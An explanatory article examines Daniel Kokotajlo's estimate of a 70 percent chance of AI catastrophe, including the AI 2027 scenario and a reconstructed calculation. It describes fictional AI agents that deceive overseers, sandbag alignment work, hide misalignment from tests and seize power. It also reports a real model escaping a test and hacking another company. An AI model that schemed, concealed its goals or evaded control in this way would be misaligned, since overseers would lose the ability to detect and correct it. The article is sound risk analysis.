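# Daniel Kokotajlo's 70 percent estimate of an AI catastrophe

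## The estimate, who gave it and what it refers to

Daniel Kokotajlo is a researcher who forecasts the development of AI. In June 2024, two months after he left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, he estimated a 70 percent chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He has since repeated that number, or one near it, several times, and in July 2026 his estimate was still "something like 70%". Most of the well-known people who have publicly given such a probability chose a lower one, although a few went above 90 percent.

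Kokotajlo has worded the estimate differently from one interview to the next. The differences affect whether the 70 percent covers only extinction or other disasters too, whether it means within a few years or at any time, and whether it assumes that companies and governments carry on as they are. Many people who repeat the estimate take it for a forecast that AI will kill everyone, sometimes by a particular year, which is not quite what he has said.

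### From philosophy to forecasting

Kokotajlo earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at the University of Notre Dame in 2014 and a master's at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 2017, with a thesis on how people should assign probabilities to claims about their own place in the world. He began a doctorate but left to work on AI, first at AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on how fast the technology will progress, and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. In August 2021 he published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote in 2025 that a number of its predictions had proved prescient.

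OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He worked on AI governance, or how companies and governments should make decisions about AI, and part of his job was to forecast how quickly the systems would improve. He resigned in April 2024. "I lost hope that they would act responsibly," he said in a statement that the New York Post (2024) printed that June. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He then helped to organise an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned about the risks of their own work.

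He now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as the project's founder and executive director in a 2025 interview. The project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario with dates that describes how companies might build AI they cannot control. It has since published a second scenario, AI 2040.

### What the terms mean

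Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. The standard is loose, and definitions differ. OpenAI, whose founding charter makes AGI the company's mission, defines it as autonomous systems that can perform the most economically valuable work, according to Fortune (2024). Superintelligence is a much higher standard, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at every task, and also faster and cheaper. The two are easy to confuse because Kokotajlo expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence once AI systems can do the research that improves AI. But a forecast of AGI by some year is not a forecast of superintelligence by that year, let alone of a disaster.

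Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour that its developers intend. Developers train a modern system on many examples, reward the behaviour they like, and test the result. Because they don't write its goals into it directly, a system can pass the tests and still have goals that nobody intended. Such a system is misaligned. As long as people can switch it off or retrain it, this is a nuisance or perhaps an accident. Loss of control means that people can no longer do so, and AI systems keep acting against their wishes. If misaligned systems then gain lasting power over humanity, researchers call this a misaligned takeover.

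None of these is the same as extinction. The open letter of June 2024, as the New York Post quotes it, lists among the dangers "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The word "potentially" makes extinction only a possible result of losing control. People might lose control and still survive if the machines ignored them or kept them around for some reason. Most people who worry about AI would call both outcomes doom, whether or not surviving that way is much better than dying out.

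P(doom) is slang for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or something comparable; the "p" stands for probability. The expression seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in reasoning and AI. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model and some eminent computer scientists had begun to warn of the dangers. A p(doom) is a degree of belief, since there is no record of other civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. A p(doom) of 70 percent means that someone expects the event about as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball from a bag of seven red balls and three white ones.

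People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe don't all mean the same event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using powerful AI as a weapon to systems slipping out of human control. The article reports a 10 to 20 percent estimate for human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, and a 25 percent estimate for things going "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's estimate covers a much wider range of outcomes, so his higher figure doesn't mean he is more worried than Hinton.

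A person's estimate can vary widely depending on which event it refers to. In a 2023 blog post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave a little under 50 percent to the possibility that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 22 percent to an AI takeover and about 20 percent to the death of most humans within those ten years. His p(doom) is therefore about 50 or about 20 percent, depending on which event is meant. Newspapers have often reported Kokotajlo's 70 percent without such a breakdown.

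### The statements in order

The estimate first appeared prominently in an article by Roose in the New York Times on 4 June 2024, about the employees behind the open letter. Roose reported that Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 and a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The description of the catastrophe is Roose's paraphrase. Roose gave no deadline or condition for the 70 percent estimate.

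On 3 April 2025, the day the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, Kokotajlo appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where his figure was 70 to 80 percent. The following month Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, introduced him as "herald of the apocalypse" on the podcast Interesting Times. Douthat's summary of the forecast was less one-sided. He said that by 2027 "some kind of machine god" might be here, and that it might bring a strange utopia without scarcity or might threaten to kill everyone. The other 30 percent in Kokotajlo's estimate can therefore include very good futures, as well as ones that resemble the present.

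Kokotajlo came closest to tying the number to extinction alone in March 2026, on the American satirical news programme The Daily Show. The fullest account, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*, quotes him as speaking of "a 70% chance of all humans dead or something similarly bad" and answering "extinction" when asked to clarify. It also quotes a separate remark, "I would guess something like five years".

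Kokotajlo next repeated the estimate in The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a two-hour interview with the British podcaster Steven Bartlett, published on 13 July. He told Bartlett that we are headed to a bad place "if things don't change", and put the chance of this at "something like 70%". Extinction came up as one possibility among several. The programme's title refers to a 70 percent chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but its description gives his estimate as a 70 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction.

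In late November 2026, Kokotajlo corrected the stronger version of the claim during a debate with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel opened by describing Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied, "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He said instead that "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies" we will probably lose control, with misaligned AIs "running the show" in a couple of years.

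Kokotajlo said "probably" in that passage and gave no percentage. The passage is still the most useful of the statements for working out what he means, because he was correcting the popular version of his view, which he had just heard.

### Which outcomes count

These statements best fit the reading that Kokotajlo gives about 70 percent to a broad class of terrible outcomes that prominently includes extinction. Roose described the event as destruction *or* catastrophic harm, the Daily Show wording was "all humans dead *or* something similarly bad", and Bartlett heard a list of outcomes. In November 2026, Kokotajlo was willing to call it probable that misaligned AIs end up in charge, and he offered this in place of everyone being dead.

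Kokotajlo's one-word answer on The Daily Show is evidence against this, but how strong it is depends on the question he was asked, and accounts of the exchange differ. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's account, the interviewer simply asks him to clarify. Telecomlive's *AI could lead to human extinction in just 5 years* has a slightly longer reply, "Correct. Extinction." The word "correct" only makes sense if the interviewer had just proposed an interpretation, and gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026) includes one: "All humans dead?"

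If the interviewer asked "All humans dead?" after Kokotajlo said "all humans dead or something similarly bad", then the reply "Correct. Extinction" can be read in two ways. The interviewer may have been checking that he had heard the first half of the phrase properly. In that case Kokotajlo confirmed that he literally meant every human, and the 70 percent still included "something similarly bad". Or the interviewer may have been asking whether the 70 percent was for extinction alone, in which case Kokotajlo agreed to a stronger claim than the one he had just made. The gentic.news article is weak evidence about the question, because it is machine-written and, by its own description, relies on a social media post about the interview.

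The stronger claim, that 70 percent is the chance of extinction alone, is also doubtful for another reason. If the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is also 70 percent, then the similarly bad outcomes have almost no chance of happening without extinction. Someone could believe that if they thought misaligned AIs would always kill everyone in the end, but then it would be odd to keep mentioning the other outcomes, as Kokotajlo did both before and after. He probably thinks the chance of extinction is somewhat below 70 percent and didn't separate the two in a short television exchange. His public statements don't make clear how far below 70 percent he would put it.

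It is also unclear how bad an outcome must be to belong in the class. Permanent rule by AIs that do not care about people surely belongs, even if the people live. A war or an engineered epidemic that killed hundreds of millions, but from which civilisation recovered, would be catastrophic harm in ordinary English and so would fall under Roose's wording, but it is hard to see it as "similarly bad" to everybody's death. The June 2024 estimate may therefore cover more outcomes than the March 2026 one, though both are 70 percent.

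### By what date

Kokotajlo has not put a deadline on the 70 percent in any of these statements. The idea that he did comes from the Daily Show interview, where a remark about "something like five years" came close to the remark about extinction, and several writers combined the two. The CSR Journal's *Former OpenAI Researcher Warns AI Risks May Emerge Sooner Than Expected* gives a 70 percent possibility of significant human loss, including extinction within the next five years. A paragraph later, it describes the five years as the time we might have left to address the problem, which is a different claim. The five years could also be his guess for when superintelligence will arrive, or for when people will lose the ability to switch AI off. The published accounts do not include the question he was answering.

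The gentic.news version goes further and gives a year for extinction in its headline, "by 2029". The body of the article has the looser "within approximately five years", but five years from March 2026 is 2031. A reader who saw only the headline would think Kokotajlo had predicted extinction by a specific year, which he did not do in any of the quoted remarks. The article also misdates the open letter of June 2024 to July.

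The 70 percent estimate cannot refer to a catastrophe by 2027. In June 2024 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by that year. If, as he assumes, the catastrophe requires AI at least that capable, its chance by 2027 is at most 50 percent, and at least 20 of the 70 points must come from later years. Similarly, a 70 percent chance of extinction by 2029 would require at least a 70 percent chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then. In November 2026 Patel summarised Kokotajlo's probability for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 only as higher than 50 percent. That could be above or below 70 percent, so it neither excludes the 2029 reading nor supports it.

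There is also the way the number has behaved over time. In November 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI, the date by which he thinks its arrival is as likely as not, into the 2030s, and a year later he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. If the 70 percent had been a forecast for a fixed year close at hand, it should have dropped when he expected AI later. It stayed about where it was. This is what one would expect of a probability without a deadline, which depends on how the arrival of superintelligence goes and only indirectly on when it comes. (It is also what one would expect of a round number that a person does not recalculate very often, so the point should not carry too much weight.)

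In the conversation with Erdil, Kokotajlo uses the short horizon, "a couple years", for people losing control to misaligned AIs. The deaths, if they come, could come much later. Someone who thinks that people will lose control in 2028 and die out in 2035 can sincerely deny that we will probably all be dead in a couple of years, and also answer "extinction" when a television host asks where it all ends. This is the simplest way to reconcile Kokotajlo's remarks of March and November 2026, which sound contradictory.

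### On what condition

Since July 2026 Kokotajlo has explicitly attached a condition to the estimate. He told Bartlett it applied "if things don't change", and told Patel it applied unless the AI companies slow down substantially. Telecomlive's earlier account of the Daily Show exchange also includes a condition, "if current trends continue unchecked", but the phrase is outside the quotation marks and may be the reporter's addition. Roose's June 2024 report gives no condition.

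A conditional probability and an overall one can differ by quite a lot. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that governments and companies do change course, and that the risk of catastrophe in that case is 20 percent. If Kokotajlo's 70 percent applies only to a world that does not change, the overall risk is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

If 70 percent is his overall figure and already accounts for the chance that the world changes course, then the risk without that change must be higher than 70 percent. With the same made-up inputs, it is 82.5 percent. So two people could both quote him correctly and still differ by 10 percentage points on the overall risk he thinks humanity faces, and by 12.5 points on the risk if nobody acts.

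The gap between the two readings shrinks as a change of course becomes less likely. If the chance of a change is 5 percent instead of 20, the first reading gives an overall risk of 67.5 percent, and "something like 70%" fits both readings. Kokotajlo may well have thought in 2024 that a slowdown was too unlikely for the distinction to be worth making, but that is a guess.

Kokotajlo's 2026 statements are most naturally read as conditional. He said that we are headed to a bad place if things don't change and then gave a number, which is probably his estimate for the case where things don't change. But people often say "if things don't change" when they mean "as things are going". If he meant that, the number is simply his forecast, with a note that the outcome is not inevitable. The record does not show which he meant in 2024.

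It is clearer what would count as a change, because by the summer of 2026 Kokotajlo had a proposal of his own. The AI 2040 scenario sets out Plan A, under which the United States and China agree to slow the development of AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a long interview with him recorded on 27 and 28 July, two weeks after the Bartlett episode came out, stress that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. They also mention that he discussed the most likely alternatives, some good and some disastrous. A few voluntary safety measures at one company would presumably not count as a change, since in November he asked for a substantial slowdown of the companies in general. The plan shows which change he has in mind but not how likely he thinks it is, and without that probability nobody can turn "70 percent if things don't change" into an overall risk.

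## Kokotajlo's argument for a high figure

Kokotajlo argues from a causal chain in which AI companies automate programming and then the rest of AI research, which speeds up progress until it produces superintelligence. Nobody can check what goals these systems have, and the goals turn out to be wrong. Competition still leads companies and governments to give the systems real power in the economy and the military. The systems cooperate with people only as long as they need human help.

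*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, presents the fullest version of the argument as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, better explains the reasons behind the story. In it, Luisa Rodriguez repeatedly asks Kokotajlo why he expects events to unfold as they do.

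AI 2027 is written as a story because its authors find most claims about the future too vague. They wrote each period to follow from the one before, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the disastrous ending first and added a more hopeful one afterwards.

A detailed story has a drawback as an argument for a probability, because each added detail makes the whole story less likely. AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures. The year 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. The story can show that there is a route to catastrophe on which no step looks absurd. A 70 percent estimate also requires believing that most other possible futures end similarly, which the story can't establish.

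### Automating the researchers first

Kokotajlo's argument starts with AI companies choosing to automate AI research before law or accounting, because a company that automates its own research can improve its product faster than its rivals can. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he expects most people to still be doing their jobs much as they do now when the systems inside these companies become superintelligent.

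He also thinks AI research is comparatively easy to automate. Current systems need many more examples than a person does to learn a new task, which he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 is the best remaining reason to expect progress to stall. But an AI company can get examples of AI research by recording thousands of employees at work and having hundreds of thousands of AI agents run experiments, and it is fairly easy to see which experiments led to a better model. If AI needs a new idea before it can do some other job, such as politics, he expects automated researchers to find that idea sooner than people would have.

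*AI 2027* puts numbers on the acceleration with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week, with AI helping, as it would make in a week and a half without. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, though. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. In June, therefore, overall progress is

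½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

times as fast as before, which the authors give as about five.

AI 2027 includes other limits on the speed of AI progress. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a system that programs better than any person, in March 2027. They are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the rate of algorithmic progress, because experiments still take computer time and each extra programmer adds less than the last. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week only once it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research as a whole. Superintelligence follows in December 2027.

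This is the most carefully argued step in the argument, but the margin of error is very wide. In the story, it takes a year to get from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that is better than everyone at everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought this could go up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end it would take five years, enough time for people to do a good deal of safety work.

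### Failures that do not show

OpenBrain has a document, the Spec, that lists the goals, rules and principles its AI should follow. The company can train a system towards the Spec, but nobody can look inside the system to check whether the training worked. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but this works only where the trainers can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. A system that is honest when someone can check, and otherwise does whatever earns the most reward, will score higher than one that is always honest.

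In the story, Agent-3 at first flatters its users and sometimes makes up data. With more honesty training this happens less often, but the researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Its successor, Agent-4, comes out of training with a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI research. It treats the rules roughly as a chief executive treats regulations that get in the way of profit (the authors warn that this is a loose, human way of describing it). Instead of trying to escape, Agent-4 does its work, keeps OpenBrain's trust and plans to build the next system, Agent-5, around its own goals rather than the Spec.

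Kokotajlo gave the general version of this argument to 80,000 Hours in July 2026. Engineers normally get a technology to work by finding and fixing its failures. This only works if the failures show up, and he thinks the worst AI failures may not show up until it is too late to fix them. An AI agent that knows a lot about its own situation could notice that its goals differ from what its developers want, and hide this until it no longer has to.

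Concealment can make a safety test uninformative. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the systems produced by some training method are misaligned, and that aligned systems always pass the test. If misaligned systems pass 20 percent of the time, then a pass lowers the chance that a system is misaligned from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If misaligned systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, they always pass, and the chance stays at 50 percent no matter how often developers repeat the test. Concealment can also make failed retraining look successful. Developers who retrain a system whenever they catch it misbehaving may eventually stop catching it, whether they have removed the bad behaviour or only taught the system to hide it.

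This argument shows that good test results are weak evidence of alignment in a system clever enough to recognise a test. It doesn't show that the system is misaligned, since the 50 percent in the example was an assumption. Kokotajlo's case for misalignment rests on separate claims about training. He thinks companies often train systems on flawed exercises, including programming problems that nobody could solve in the intended way, so that a system can earn its reward only by cheating. The companies try to remove these exercises, but this isn't their highest priority because they are racing each other.

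Scott Alexander, one of the 2025 scenario's five authors, gives his own reasons in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) for expecting the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable. More capable systems act more independently and can scheme more coherently. They also have options that never came up in training, and may draw stranger lessons from their training.

Long-term concealment also requires a goal worth waiting for. Companies mostly train today's systems on tasks that are graded within a day. When an OpenAI model broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, Kokotajlo guessed that it just wanted a high score. He expects AI systems to develop longer-term goals as companies give them longer work, such as running a division for its annual profit. His prediction seems reasonable, but it concerns systems nobody has built yet.

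*AI 2027* itself states one more condition. The systems known in 2025 did their long reasoning in English, which people could read. In the story, a breakthrough lets Agent-3 and its successors reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. If the systems that first automate AI research still reason mostly in English, and the text faithfully reflects what they are doing, misalignment would be much easier to notice. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

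### The vote on Agent-4

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs their workings, as if the copies had been putting some of their ability into doing the work badly. Probes, which detect particular patterns of activity inside the system, indicate that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 until it knows more, but DeepCent is two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to go back, and the story splits into two versions at that decision.

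In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own ends. The rest of the plot depends on people handing over power, which Kokotajlo argues they would do willingly. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a country without a robot industry run by superintelligence would lose wars to a country that had one, and that investors would fund the robots for the profits even without a rival. He started from the speed at which the United States converted car factories to aircraft production in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could manage a similar change about five times faster. He assumed that no international regulation would interfere.

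In the scenario, Agent-5 advises officials, who nearly always take its advice. In 2028 the American and Chinese systems each tell their own side that the other is building terrible weapons. AI 2027 suggests the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. By the end of the year the new factories are making a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs then agree on a joint successor, which waits to act until it is very unlikely to lose. In 2030, when people are in the way of its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. The last good chance to stop it was at the end of 2027, when the economy was booming and the public was unusually cheerful.

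In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the Agent-4 copies' shared memory, brings in outside researchers, questions copies separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds weaker systems that reason in readable English, then gradually builds more capable ones. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Within a few years there are cures for many diseases, a basic income and far fewer conflicts between countries.

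Kokotajlo doesn't regard this as a safe path. He and his co-authors call their technical assumptions here optimistic, and they don't endorse many of the characters' choices. When superintelligence arrives, the safety team still can't be sure it is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests. DeepCent is close behind, so there is no time to find out. If the superintelligence is aligned, between ten and twenty executives and officials control an army of superintelligences, and they might give up that power or keep it for good. Alexander sums up the likely outcome of the original scenario as "oligarchy or extinction".

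A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), removes two of the conditions that made the hopeful branch possible. OpenBrain now has two strong competitors only a month behind, and it no longer simply shuts down Agent-4 after finding it misaligned.

### Time, competition and distrust

Much of the case for keeping Agent-4 depends on those two months, and Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. He told 80,000 Hours that developers may go through several new designs and many training runs, and that having to stop and redo something a few times would add to the delay. Safe systems may also cost more, just as a car with seat belts costs more than one without. If unreadable reasoning turned out to be five times more efficient than English, a company that stuck to English would give up that efficiency.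 He also finds the idea of a much faster solution absurd, because he can't think of a time in history when people solved a problem this deep in three months.

Kokotajlo accepts in principle that AI will speed up safety research as well. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, three months would bring about 13 years of ordinary progress. He doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could do it in a few years if they were honestly trying to help. However, people would first have to build AI researchers they could trust, and do much of that work at human speed. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to help align Agent-4 before verifying that Agent-3 can be trusted. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that alignment is probably solvable, but that people won't give themselves enough time to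 solve it.

Competition determines how much time there is. Kokotajlo describes three courses a US president could take without a deal with China. Plan D is the default, in which the companies race ahead at full speed. Under Plan C, the United States uses up its lead by adding safety rules, but only as many as it can without letting China overtake it. This allows a delay of a few months at most, and he thinks more than a year is needed. Plan B tries to stretch the lead by sabotaging Chinese AI, which risks a conflict. The deal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by contrast, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

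Short timelines make this shortage worse, because the sooner AI research is automated, the less work safety researchers will have finished by then. After that, a company that pauses out of caution also falls further behind. With a multiplier of 50, a one-month pause means giving up about four years of algorithmic progress at the old human rate, and a rival that keeps going can take the lead.

Competition can also shorten the lead. In 2025 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies leave out some security measures, such as keeping research teams from talking to one another, because the measures would slow the companies down. In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, cutting DeepCent's lag from about six months to two.

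Even if a company has a few months to spare, Kokotajlo doesn't count on it to use them all for safety. He resigned from OpenAI because he had stopped expecting it to act responsibly. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that their quick fixes worked. This matters more because the evidence against Agent-4 is ambiguous. Careful leaders might stop on a suspicion, but leaders who want to continue can always ask for proof, and they won't get it in time if the failure is hidden.

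The three inputs don't matter equally, however. On Kokotajlo's account, competition matters more than anyone's character. Even if he trusted every company completely, a responsible leader could slow down only until its rivals caught up. An agreement between governments to slow down would leave him with much less to fear from a bad decision by one company, even if he trusted none of them, so it makes sense that his preferred remedy is a treaty.

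All three inputs also depend heavily on the assumption that automated research will be very fast. If it only doubled the rate of progress, a one-month pause would forgo two months of ordinary progress instead of four years, and a rival two months behind would be much less frightening. Someone who doubts the acceleration should therefore discount all three rather than treat them as independent reasons for a high estimate.

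### Five dangers, ranked

In July 2026, Kokotajlo named the five biggest problems with building superintelligence on the present course, ranked by how much they concern him and his co-authors. He put loss of control first, telling 80,000 Hours that, under current conditions, AIs are more likely than not to turn on humans.

His second concern is concentration of power. He fears that one to three companies will take over most of the world's work, while a few people choose the values of those companies' AIs in secret. His nearest example is the 2028 American election, by which time many voters will get their news through AI systems. A company could slant the answers slightly and plausibly deny it. Later, whoever commanded a robot army could stage a coup without needing soldiers to cooperate. In his 2025 conversation with 80,000 Hours, he applied the same worry to the AIs themselves, saying that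 if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their few best systems, about "10 minds" get to decide almost everything.

A third world war came next. A government with nuclear weapons but no superintelligence, such as Russia's, might fear that a rival's AI was about to find a way to neutralise its arsenal, and might act first. The fourth danger was the loss of nearly all jobs. People would also lose political influence, because governments have less reason to care about citizens who contribute nothing to the economy or the army. The last was misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states. He thinks defenders with more money and better AI can mostly cope with that, except perhaps with biological weapons, where a single attacker might do more damage than any number of defenders could prevent. Axios' *First look* (2026), an article about the AI 2040 plan, also lists control,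 power and jobs among the dangers, along with governments having too little time to make policy.

The two dangers at the top of the ranking are partly alternatives, since either nobody commands the AIs or a few people do. They correspond to the two endings of *AI 2027*, which helps explain why Kokotajlo finds the slowdown ending dangerous. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow and nothing else changed, the danger of nobody commanding the AIs would shrink, but the danger of a few people commanding them would grow, because a would-be dictator needs AIs that reliably obey.

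The lower-ranked dangers can also make the higher-ranked ones more likely. Fear of losing a war is a reason to put AI in charge of weapons, and people whose work nobody needs have less power to object. So the 70 percent can't be split among the five dangers, and Kokotajlo hasn't tried to do so. The ranking reflects concern, which combines how likely a danger is with how bad it would be.

### The link that matters most

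Kokotajlo's conclusion depends most on the claim that companies won't manage to build aligned systems, or recognise misaligned ones, in the time they have. If AIs had the goals their developers intended, there would be no takeover by misaligned AIs, even if progress were as fast as he expects and governments handed over as much power as he fears. A small group could still end up in control, so his estimate might not fall to zero, but most of the argument for extinction would no longer hold.

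He has argued for some parts of this claim better than for others. The case that tests can miss misalignment is strong for systems that know when someone is testing them. The case that ordinary training produces bad goals is weaker. It rests on what training rewards, but a system rewarded for cheating on some tasks won't necessarily develop a lasting wish for power. *AI 2027* calls its account of Agent-4's goals one specific hypothesis and notes that researchers don't agree on what goals early AGI would have. His claim that alignment will take more than a year is mostly a judgement, based on how hard the problem looks and how long hard problems usually take.

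The last step, from losing control to everyone dying, is closer to an assumption. Agent-4 has practically no concern for what people want, much as most people have none for what insects want, and its successors inherit this indifference. The story would end differently if even a little concern survived training, because an AI that controlled the resources of the solar system could spare the Earth while giving up very little. That outcome would still count towards the 70 percent, though not as extinction.

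## How the parts add up to about 70 percent

Kokotajlo does not appear to have published a calculation behind the 70 percent he gave in June 2024, so any account of how it adds up is a reconstruction. One can be built from other estimates he has published. In 2021 he assigned a probability to each of six steps to an AI catastrophe. In July 2026 he and his co-authors estimated how likely people are to take each of several approaches to AI, and how likely each is to end in a takeover by misaligned systems.

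The total risk is the chance of each course multiplied by the chance of catastrophe on that course, added up over all the courses:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Here p is the chance that people take a course and r is the risk if they do. The courses must not overlap, and their chances must add up to 100 percent.

### Weighing the courses

"Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to AI 2040 by its co-author Eli Lifland, contains both kinds of number. Hamamoto (2026) reports its main figures in *What Is AI 2040?*, an explainer updated in October. Lifland compares five courses, each starting in early 2029: Plan D (the race), Plan B (sabotage of China), Plan A (the verified slowdown) and two versions of Plan C. In one version, the leading company uses up its lead by slowing down for at least a month, without any new regulation. In the other, domestic regulation slows the American companies by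 at least two months. Even in the race, the companies spend at least 1 percent of their resources on safety.

The takeover risks in the table are Lifland's own medians. The odds are ranges across the five authors who gave estimates. The last two steps, rescaling the midpoints of those ranges to total 100 percent and multiplying, are arithmetic on the published figures.

| Course | Odds that it happens | Midpoint, rescaled | Takeover risk | Contribution to the total |
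|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 25–50% | 41.9% | 75% | 31.4 points |
| Leader burns its lead | 10–20% | 16.8% | 60% | 10.1 points |
| Domestic regulation | 8–25% | 18.4% | 55% | 10.1 points |
| Sabotage of China | 8–15% | 12.8% | 50% | 6.4 points |
| Verified slowdown | 3–15% | 10.1% | 28% | 2.8 points |
| Total | | 100% | | about 61% |

The race accounts for just over half of the total because it is both the most likely course and the most dangerous. Under the race, Lifland expects it to take about a year to get from AI that automates programming to AI that could take over, compared with about six years under the slowdown. The race allows about 200 researcher-years of safety work and the slowdown allows a million. He still estimates a 28 percent risk under the slowdown, despite 5,000 times as much safety work.

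The midpoints add up to 89.5 percent before rescaling. The remaining 10.5 percent covers other courses, including a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, and rescaling assumes these are as risky as the average of the five. The total would be 54 percent if they were perfectly safe and 65 percent if they always ended in takeover. Assuming perfect safety is too optimistic, because the authors expect a shutdown agreement to break down eventually and the race to resume.

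The midpoint for the race is also a little misleading, because four of the five authors put its odds between 25 and 30 percent and only Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put them at 50. Using the average of the five estimates instead lowers the total by about one point.

So far the sum covers only takeover, but Kokotajlo's figure also includes other terrible outcomes. Lifland also estimated the chance of a great future on each course, from 10 percent in a race to 42 percent under the slowdown. With the same weights, that comes to about 20 percent overall. Takeover and great futures together leave about 20 percent for futures in which AI doesn't take over but things don't go very well either. Some of these would be dictatorships or the aftermath of a world war, and others would just be disappointing. To get from 61 to 70 percent, a little under half of this remainder would have to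 count as catastrophe, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise values of these numbers. He is confident only that the verified slowdown is much better than the alternatives he compared it with. His figures also vary between parts of AI 2040. His table implies a 60 percent risk if the leader burns its lead, but according to Hamamoto, his estimate in the chapter on that course is about 50/50. A ten-point gap between two totals may therefore not mean much.

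### Kokotajlo's own entries

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than Lifland about most of this. He thinks a full race is 30 percent likely and puts the takeover risk in it at 90 percent. If the leader uses up its lead, he puts the risk at roughly 70 percent. Under the verified slowdown, all the authors put the risk between 19 and 30 percent. They based these individual figures on somewhat looser assumptions than Lifland used for his table.

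The remaining inputs have to be guesses. Suppose Kokotajlo agrees with Lifland that domestic regulation is 5 points safer than burning the lead, and sabotage 10 points safer. Suppose he also puts the risk under the slowdown at 25 percent, and the odds of every course except the race at the midpoints. The total is then

(30 × 90% + 15 × 70% + 16.5 × 65% + 11.5 × 60% + 9 × 25%) ÷ 82 = 70%.

The total comes out at exactly 70 percent partly by luck. Other odds within the authors' ranges give between 66 and 76 percent. The sum also leaves out the 18 percent chance of some other course, and depending on how dangerous that is, the total could be from 57 to 75 percent. Still, reasonable assumptions are enough to get from his 2026 entries to roughly the number he gave in 2024.

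Takeover alone brings the sum to 70 percent. Adding some probability for dictatorships and wars, in the same proportion as for Lifland, would bring it to about 77 percent. That is within the 70 to 80 percent that Kokotajlo gave on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, but a little high for "something like 70%".

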